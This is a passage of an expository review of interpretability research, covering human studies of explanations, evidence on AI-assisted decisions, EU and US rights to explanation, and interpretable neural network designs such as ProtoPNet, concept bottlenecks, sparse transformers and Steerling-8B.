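weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. Again, the results did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

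In this third experiment, however, visible weights no longer stopped people from correcting the model's mistakes. Participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, so perhaps they had already noticed the odd apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted the earlier participants. To test this, they gave some people in the fourth experiment a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the message corrected the model more, and seeing the weights made no significant difference to them. Among people who didn't get it, those who saw the weights again corrected the model's mistakes less.

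The participants were not experts, and they received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of performance. Estate agents with money at stake might examine the model more carefully. But a linear model with two features and round weights is about as readable as a model can be, and even a faithful view of it did not ensure that participants used it well. Designers of readable models therefore have as much reason to test them on their intended users as designers of post-hoc explanations do.

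### Which rules slow readers down

Some methods penalise a model's size on the assumption that every extra rule or condition makes it harder to understand. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much difficulty different kinds of complexity cause. They wrote rule sets that recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people but kept only the 367 who met their standard, mainly by passing practice questions.

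| Change to the rules | Effect on the time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds longer |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6–2.4 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | about 6 seconds longer |
| Writing the concepts out inside the rules instead of defining them separately | 8–13 seconds shorter |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9–1.9 seconds longer, not significant |

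Lage and colleagues expected people to work faster when a designer defined a recurring combination of conditions, such as "windy and raining", once as a concept, such as "bad weather". Instead, people were faster with fewer, longer rules that spelled everything out. A penalty that counts only rules and conditions could therefore favour the slower version. Length had a statistically clear effect in only one of the two settings, meals or medicines.

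None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which a doctor in an emergency can't always do. The type of question mattered more. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a changed fact would alter the decision. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer this kind of question than to predict a recommendation, and they got it wrong more often.

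### Are shorter rules more convincing?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish two qualities that people often expect short rules to have. A model is *comprehensible* if people can apply it to new cases without mistakes, and *plausible* if they are likely to accept it. The researchers showed people 158 pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. The rules in a pair were mostly about equally reliable and covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule listed gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore print colour.

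| Subject of the rules | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Film ratings | −0.01 (not significant) |

People did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any subject, and on two subjects they preferred longer ones. The effect was largest for mushrooms, but that result comes from only ten pairs of rules.

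The conjunction fallacy may be one reason people prefer longer rules. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% of people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may misread "and", since "friends and colleagues" can include friends who aren't colleagues. When Fürnkranz and colleagues began by testing people on the logical meaning of "and", the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared. For mushrooms, the correlation between rule length and preference fell only to 0.28 and was still significant.

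In another experiment, people saw how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. They preferred the more reliable rules but ignored the number of films, although a success rate based on 55 films is much less certain than one based on 995.

Sparsity may make a model easier to apply, but these results don't suggest that it makes the model more convincing. In a 1993 study, doctors even rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. This doesn't mean designers should aim for plausibility, because people found some longer rules more convincing even though they were no more reliable. Adding conditions to please readers could therefore increase their trust without improving the model.

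### Practitioners and their tools

Even data scientists can trust explanations too much. For a paper published in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 of them use interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, summarise the finding: the data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the results too much. One tool displayed SHAP values, and the other displayed additive models of the kind that exposed the asthma pattern. According to Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, the data scientists struggled to explain the concepts behind both but still found them useful. Misplaced trust is therefore a problem for readable models too.

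Alvarez-Melis and colleagues saw something similar when ten practitioners tried their weight-of-evidence explanations on a model that sorts news articles into six categories. During a tutorial of about 40 minutes, seven of the ten struggled with base rates, although the method shows these separately, and most participants ended up ignoring or misusing them. They could still answer later questions that depended on base rates, perhaps because the tool also displayed the resulting probabilities. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight of evidence with a negative value of the feature. People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately. With ten people and no comparison group, the study can show what readers find difficult but not whether this method is better than others.

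Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies about their work. They distinguished people who build models, people who use them, and "model breakers", such as doctors, product managers and auditors, who look for faults and may know little about machine learning. Builders often consult model breakers before building a model, to choose features that make sense. Many builders had tried LIME and SHAP but felt uneasy about them. One got very different results each time he ran LIME. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble with methods that gave conflicting results.

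Much of the work Hong and colleagues describe is about trust between coworkers rather than trust in a model. A bank's data scientists, for instance, have to convince its risk officers that a model is needed and will not be biased. The sales staff want explanations so they can learn how to turn a refused loan into an approved one. An explanation could satisfy all these people without making any decision more accurate.

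### Do explanations improve decisions?

AI advice can improve decisions without any explanation, so a fair trial has to compare advice alone with advice plus an explanation. Three recent sources make this comparison. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with AI predictions, and finally with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a trial with 76 dermatologists. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studies parole decisions.

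| Task | Accuracy alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Diagnosing melanoma | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Deciding on parole | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |

Only the dermatologists gained significantly from the explanations. Their average gain was 2.8 percentage points, a small effect by the usual convention (Cohen's d = 0.29). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The neurosurgeons' 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance, though a study of 35 people could also miss a small benefit.

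The parole study shows why studies should measure more than accuracy. Explanations about fairness did not change overall accuracy, but they significantly reduced differences between racial groups and between the sexes, including differences in how often people wrongly refused parole.

The medical evidence is thin. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 people who were not medical experts rated counterfactuals above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted GradCAM heat maps. Neither result shows that diagnoses improved.

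Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from many fields in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23), and explanations from the AI made no significant difference to it. One possible reason is that people in these experiments rarely get feedback on their performance, which makes it hard to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), another meta-analysis, lists just ten studies that gave such feedback during the main task.

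### Following wrong advice

Explanations would be most valuable when the AI is wrong, because they could keep people from following it. But a persuasive explanation of bad advice might instead lead people to trust it, an effect that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes as a "white box paradox".

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations did not improve participants' accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.67% of the time after seeing its prediction, both with and without an explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% without an explanation to 62.0% with one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar with neutral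 explanations from a language model but lower with two kinds that aimed to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, so it is only weak evidence that persuasive explanations do harm.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a good account of when explanations help, based on a reanalysis of two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation made them more accurate. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains information about the right answer that people don't already have. Most people can tell a positive review from a negative one, but without help they classified only 51.1% of the hotel reviews correctly as fake or genuine, barely better than guessing. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first,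 then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. The message about unusual apartments similarly gave people information they had missed.

It may be better not to show people the AI's advice at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares explained advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Separate judgement was more accurate in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions, which together covered 1,423 people. In an earlier dataset on dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while separate judgement raised accuracy by three percentage points. Separate judgement did worse on fake hotel reviews, where the human judgements were little better than guesses, and it takes up a second person's time whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

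### Inspecting a model and using it

The medical trials tested explanations of models that analyze images. Scoring systems and risk graphs need similar trials with doctors, including cases that the model gets wrong. A hospital should also test separately whether a readable model helps experts find its faults and whether it helps doctors make decisions about patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their overpriced apartment after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The weights helped the researchers find a fault, but distracted participants who were pricing one apartment after another. Similarly, an expert who studies the pneumonia model's graphs before a hospital adopts it may well notice the asthma pattern, while a doctor who sees them during a busy shift may not.

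## Does the law require an explanation, and would a post-hoc one do?

Even if an explanation doesn't improve a lender's decisions, a rejected applicant may need one to challenge the refusal. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that took effect in 2018, would effectively entitle people to an explanation. The law covers any company that handles the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Goodman and Flaxman thought it could force companies to overhaul many of their standard algorithms.

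### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

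Article 22 contains no right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, which is part of the law's non-binding preamble. Articles 13 to 15 require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but do not define that phrase.

Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation would at least show how features relate to predictions, so people could check, for example, whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. In 2016 they wrote that the law "will" effectively create a right to explanation, but in the later journal version they wrote only that it "may".

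Other researchers doubted that the right existed at all. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) calls the provisions a "strange mishmash of texts" that do not clearly require an explanation and that countries might interpret differently. It describes Article 22 mainly as a way for people to stop a fully automated decision unless a human reviews it. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations, had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

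### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

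Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, and the agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and a Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to explain to her.

The Court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. It based this on Article 15, with support from recital 71, and reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The judgment sets several conditions:

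- The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula does not qualify, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
- A complicated model does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- A national court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
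- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally let trade secrets override the right.

Rudin had complained that it was unclear whether a legally required explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The words "actually applied" resolve part of this uncertainty. If a model never uses race, a surrogate that uses race would not describe the procedure actually applied, even if its fidelity were high.

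Among post-hoc methods, counterfactuals come closest to what the Court suggested. Leonelli objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This is less true of a counterfactual, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the altered input and see whether the decision changes. But a counterfactual names only the data it alters. In the test on law students, the white students' counterfactuals never mentioned race, although the network used it. The Court wants people to understand which of their data the company used, so the company would probably have to supply more than one counterfactual.

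A short readable model meets the conditions more easily. The three-rule list for predicting rearrest is both the full procedure and a concise explanation of it. The Viennese court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check them against. With a simple scoring system, she could have checked her score by adding up the points.

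### Article 86 of the AI Act

The judgment covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, not its developer, must provide these explanations.

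It is less clear when people can begin using this right. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules are in Chapter III, while *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the right already applies. However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right has no practical effect until they apply.

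Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc methods would be appropriate under Article 86, because they have proved that such explanations can be uninformative about complex models. They are computer scientists predicting how courts will read a new law. A bank might satisfy part of the article without any post-hoc method by saying that its staff reject everyone below a certain score. But if the score determines the outcome, the main elements of the decision presumably include the reasons for the score, and the objection to post-hoc methods applies.

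### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons. They can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

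For scoring systems, the commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different main reasons:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
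| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Income | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Time in job | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is 15 points in payment history when compared with those who just passed, and 15 points in income when compared with all applicants. For a system that simply adds up points, the second comparison gives the marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed.

SHAP therefore suits the American duty better than the European one, because the American notice does not have to tell applicants what change would have led to approval. The lender would still have to use marginal SHAP values, because conditional ones can be nonzero for a factor that the model ignores.

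In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons for denying credit, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of post-hoc approximations. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so this guidance may no longer reflect its policy. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it applies with or without the guidance.

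### When the two sides have opposed interests

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for legal duties like these, because the people giving and receiving the explanation have conflicting interests. A lender justifying a refusal would rather give an explanation that offers no grounds for complaint, while the applicant wants one that does. This conflict doesn't arise when an engineer debugs a model to find out what is wrong with it.

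They argue that a complex model has many possible post-hoc explanations, depending on the method, its settings and the reference data. The provider makes these choices and can pick the most convenient result. The recipient sees only that result and has no single correct explanation to compare it with.

Suppose an applicant would have got a loan with £3,000 more income, £1,000 less debt, or an address in another district. All three counterfactuals are true, but the third might lead to a discrimination claim, so the lender mentions only the first. The lender can do this without rigging the model or saying anything false, unlike in the deliberate deceptions described earlier.

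Regulators could reduce the lender's freedom by fixing the method and the baseline in advance, but the lender could still design its model to look harmless under that method. An authority with access to the model could look for the missing counterfactuals itself, but it would then hardly need the lender's explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms can often achieve the law's aims better.

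A readable model doesn't solve the problem if the company publishes only a summary. The scoring system in the table is easy to read, but a lender could still choose which of two main reasons to give an applicant. Publishing the whole system would let the applicant see both.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin would regulate the choice of model instead of relying on explanations. Her stronger proposal would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies that sold one in such cases could be held accountable, perhaps for false advertising. She thinks this could rule out commercial models that predict rearrest, and possibly those that predict credit risk, but warns that applying the rule too broadly might discourage companies from useful work.

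Her weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Those that tried the methods carelessly would risk criticism.

Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction can't easily make money from a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, which might also attract academics and charities. This seems practical for courts, which need a few widely shared models, but less so for lenders that compete on the quality of their predictions. The weaker proposal mostly avoids this problem, because a company can report an accuracy figure without publishing its model.

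Companies also argue that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score also become more creditworthy. That works for paying off debts, but not for features that only correlate with creditworthiness. If a lender favoured applicants with a certain kind of phone, people could buy the phone without becoming more likely to repay. Her reply is even weaker for fraud detection, where the people trying to improve their scores include fraudsters. But a useful counterfactual explanation also tells people what to change, so gaming is a reason to limit explanations of black boxes too.

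The hardest question is who decides whether an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box. A company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to look hard for an interpretable model that matches it, and could compare it with a poor decision tree instead. Outsiders were able to test short rule lists against COMPAS because the Broward County records were public, but most lenders' data are private.

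Even an honest comparison needs a tolerance for small differences in accuracy. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a test of that size could easily miss a one-point difference. A regulator would have to set the tolerance, choose the measure of accuracy and decide which models count as interpretable. It could then invite developers to submit models and score the models on cases the developers had not seen.

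## Can large neural networks be built to be interpretable?

Rudin's proposals work only if someone can build an interpretable model for the task. For images and language, the candidates are neural networks. Some researchers build networks with a step that people can read, while others train an ordinary network and then study how it works internally. These approaches are more alike than they are for tabular data, because most of the readable networks still have an opaque part that needs explaining.

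### Comparing parts of a picture

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and others published in 2019, classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. It might call a bird a sparrow because its head resembles the head of one known sparrow and its wing resembles the wing of another. The method has four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
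2. For each stored example, or prototype, the model finds the patch with the smallest squared distance d².
3. It converts this distance into a similarity, log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.1. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species, so a user can see which image the prototype came from.

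Chen and his co-authors tested ProtoPNet on 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each. They built it on six image networks, and its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the original network's to about 3 points above.

The model computes exactly the sum in the last step, so that part of the explanation is faithful. But the model measures resemblance between lists of numbers, while people judge it by eye. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise too faint for people to notice, or ordinary image compression, could change which part of a picture matched a prototype. A prototype also doesn't show whether its colour, shape or texture produced the match. Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed altering each of these in turn and measuring the effect, which adds a post-hoc explanation to a model meant to be interpretable without one. In a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues,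 explanations of this and other kinds led people to trust even wrong predictions.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, then uses only those concepts to predict the outcome. Pang Wei Koh, Been Kim and others introduced the name in 2020. One of their models graded the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. It first predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and then used them to predict the grade. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can correct it, and the model recalculates the grade. In simulated corrections, fixing two findings per patient reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

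The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the bird photographs, the best version was 80.1% accurate, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. The main drawback is that somebody has to label every concept in the training images.

The concepts may also carry more information than their names suggest, a fault known as concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic would be correct, but a reader would not know that gender had affected the result. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using just two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". Both concepts should have been useless on images with no 4s or 5s, yet the network still did much better than guessing, because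 the exact values of the two probabilities encoded information about the other digits.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn such worries into three conditions. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, only the concepts may affect the prediction, and the model must combine them in a way the user can follow. A leaky concept fails the first condition. They argue that a model can meet all three without losing flexibility, and they call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They report that language models built this way match equivalent opaque ones, though this is their own test of their own models. The conditions also assume that the user already has a fixed vocabulary of concepts.

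### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and may respond to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

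The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected parts that could do the task while every other part stayed frozen at its average value. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies the type from the earlier mark. Deleting a circuit's few parts severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

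Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted an unexpected failure, which is a much harder test than most post-hoc explanations face.

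At a given total size, removing more weights makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both easier to read and better at predicting code, but the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also studied only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

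*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer, so that the sparse model can help explain the other. The sparse model would then be a kind of surrogate, but one that has to match the original's internal steps as well as its outputs.

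### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs applied the concept bottleneck to a language model with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B. In the launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), the company says that any word the model generates can be traced to the input, to human concepts and to training data. Julius Adebayo, who tested saliency maps by randomising networks, is one of the model's developers.

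A large network first processes the text in the usual way and produces a list of numbers, h. The model then splits h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The score for each possible word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits in the same way. For example, a score of 9 for the word "goal" might consist of 5 from "football", 3 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. Unlike a LIME explanation, this split is exact, so setting the "football" part to zero shows what the score would be without it.

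The design also helps with the problem of removing a feature, which with SHAP can give a model an unfamiliar kind of input. Steerling learns by filling in hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its influence gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

An automatic system labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts. People rated how well the concept names fitted each concept's characteristic words, giving the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people an average of 3.50. These ratings show that the names suit the words, but not that the matching numbers inside Steerling represent only the named concepts.

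Each prediction uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones, so most of the terms in the sum may have no human meaning. The network that computes h is as opaque as any other, so Steerling shows which concepts led to a word but not why the network found those concepts in the text. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

The developers' benchmark results are mixed. The table shows average scores before and after training the models to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests.

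| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Steerling scores about 6 points below their average in the first column, but 12 points below it in the second. All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

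Training the same network with and without the concepts is a fairer way to measure how much they reduce performance. The developers did this over a thousandfold range of computing power and found a small reduction that did not grow. If outsiders can confirm this result at larger scales, it will be the best evidence so far that a language model can have a readable step and perform nearly as well.

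### An outside test of steering

If Steerling's concepts drive its output, changing them should correct its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. On the cases a physician wrote for the study, Steerling missed 85 of 132 hazards. The researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting fixed 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts fixed 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, which was not significantly different.

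This is a bad result for Steerling, but the test was hard. Over all 400 cases, the model flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart to begin with. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that the test depended on an instruction, and Steerling was a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The "best setting" also switched the hazard concepts off, even though the goal was to make the model notice hazards.

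Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts hardly affect the output because 99.92% of them are close to zero. But with 33,732 concepts, that leaves about 27 active at a time, which is roughly what to expect from a design that uses at most 32. The experiment shows that steering did not correct a model that was bad at the task. Repeating it with the instruction-trained version, on a task that the model can do, would be more informative.

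### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can also look for concepts in a network that nobody designed to have any. Been Kim and colleagues at Google published a method for this in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst would:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the numbers at one layer, known as activations.
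3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the *concept activation vector*.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would.
6. Repeat with other random pictures, and discard the result if it is no different from what meaningless vectors give.

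The fourth step takes the dot product of the gradient of the zebra score and the concept vector. If the gradient is (3, −1) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the product is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. This is positive, so more "stripes" would raise the score. If the product is positive for 80 of 100 zebras, the result is 0.8.

The analyst chooses the concept, so the explanation can use a doctor's vocabulary instead of pixels. It also describes a whole class of images, while a saliency map describes only one image. Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks where they knew whether the picture or a caption printed on it mattered more, and its scores matched what they knew. People who had only saliency maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

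However, the vector depends on the examples. If most of the striped pictures show animals outdoors, the vector may partly represent "outdoors". The result also measures how often a concept raises the score but not by how much, so a concept that raises the score only slightly for every photograph would still get a result of 1.

### Looking inside a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so they give the same explanation for two networks that reach the same outputs by different calculations. A mechanistic study can distinguish the two networks. Researchers can also test a mechanistic claim by changing part of the network and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

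Moshkovitz and colleagues nevertheless class it as post-hoc. They also accept that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable by design, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. This is a notable concession from Rudin, a co-author who objects to explaining black boxes. Her objection is strongest where someone could build a readable model instead.

Mechanistic explanations can be unfaithful too. A *probe* is a classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In the study of urgent cases, Basu and colleagues trained probes on a second language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The best probe had an AUC of 0.98, but the model itself flagged only 45% of the hazards. They describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but subtracting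 a detection rate from an AUC means little because they are different quantities.

The probe may also have learned to distinguish between sources of text, a simpler task than detecting danger. Nearly all the hazards were in cases written for the study, while most of the harmless cases were real patients' messages. A probe that only separated these two sources would have an AUC of about 0.83.

*Sparse autoencoders* are the most popular tool for finding concepts in activations. They rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In Qwen, Basu and colleagues found 3,695 dictionary items associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed none of its answers. Madsen and colleagues, who offer a rival approach, cite a 2026 study in which dictionaries trained from different random starting points contained different items, and random dictionaries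 did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Orgad and colleagues note that many mechanistic studies of language models examine how a model predicts a single word, whereas people use these models to write whole passages.

### Translating activations into English

Anthropic has tried to explain activations in plain language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to turn a list of activations into a short text and the other to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the method for general readers.

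The measure of success is

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The score reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries, then discourage them from drifting too far. The score therefore measures a form of fidelity, and a high score does not guarantee that the words have the same meaning for the second copy as for a person.

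The explanations contain some falsehoods. For a passage about a royal dynasty, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words. These rules help a careful analyst, but someone who reads only one explanation cannot tell which details are false.

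The researchers also test explanations by editing them and using the edits to change the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the explanation mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the explanation, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, so the explanation captured some of what affected the output, but not all of it.

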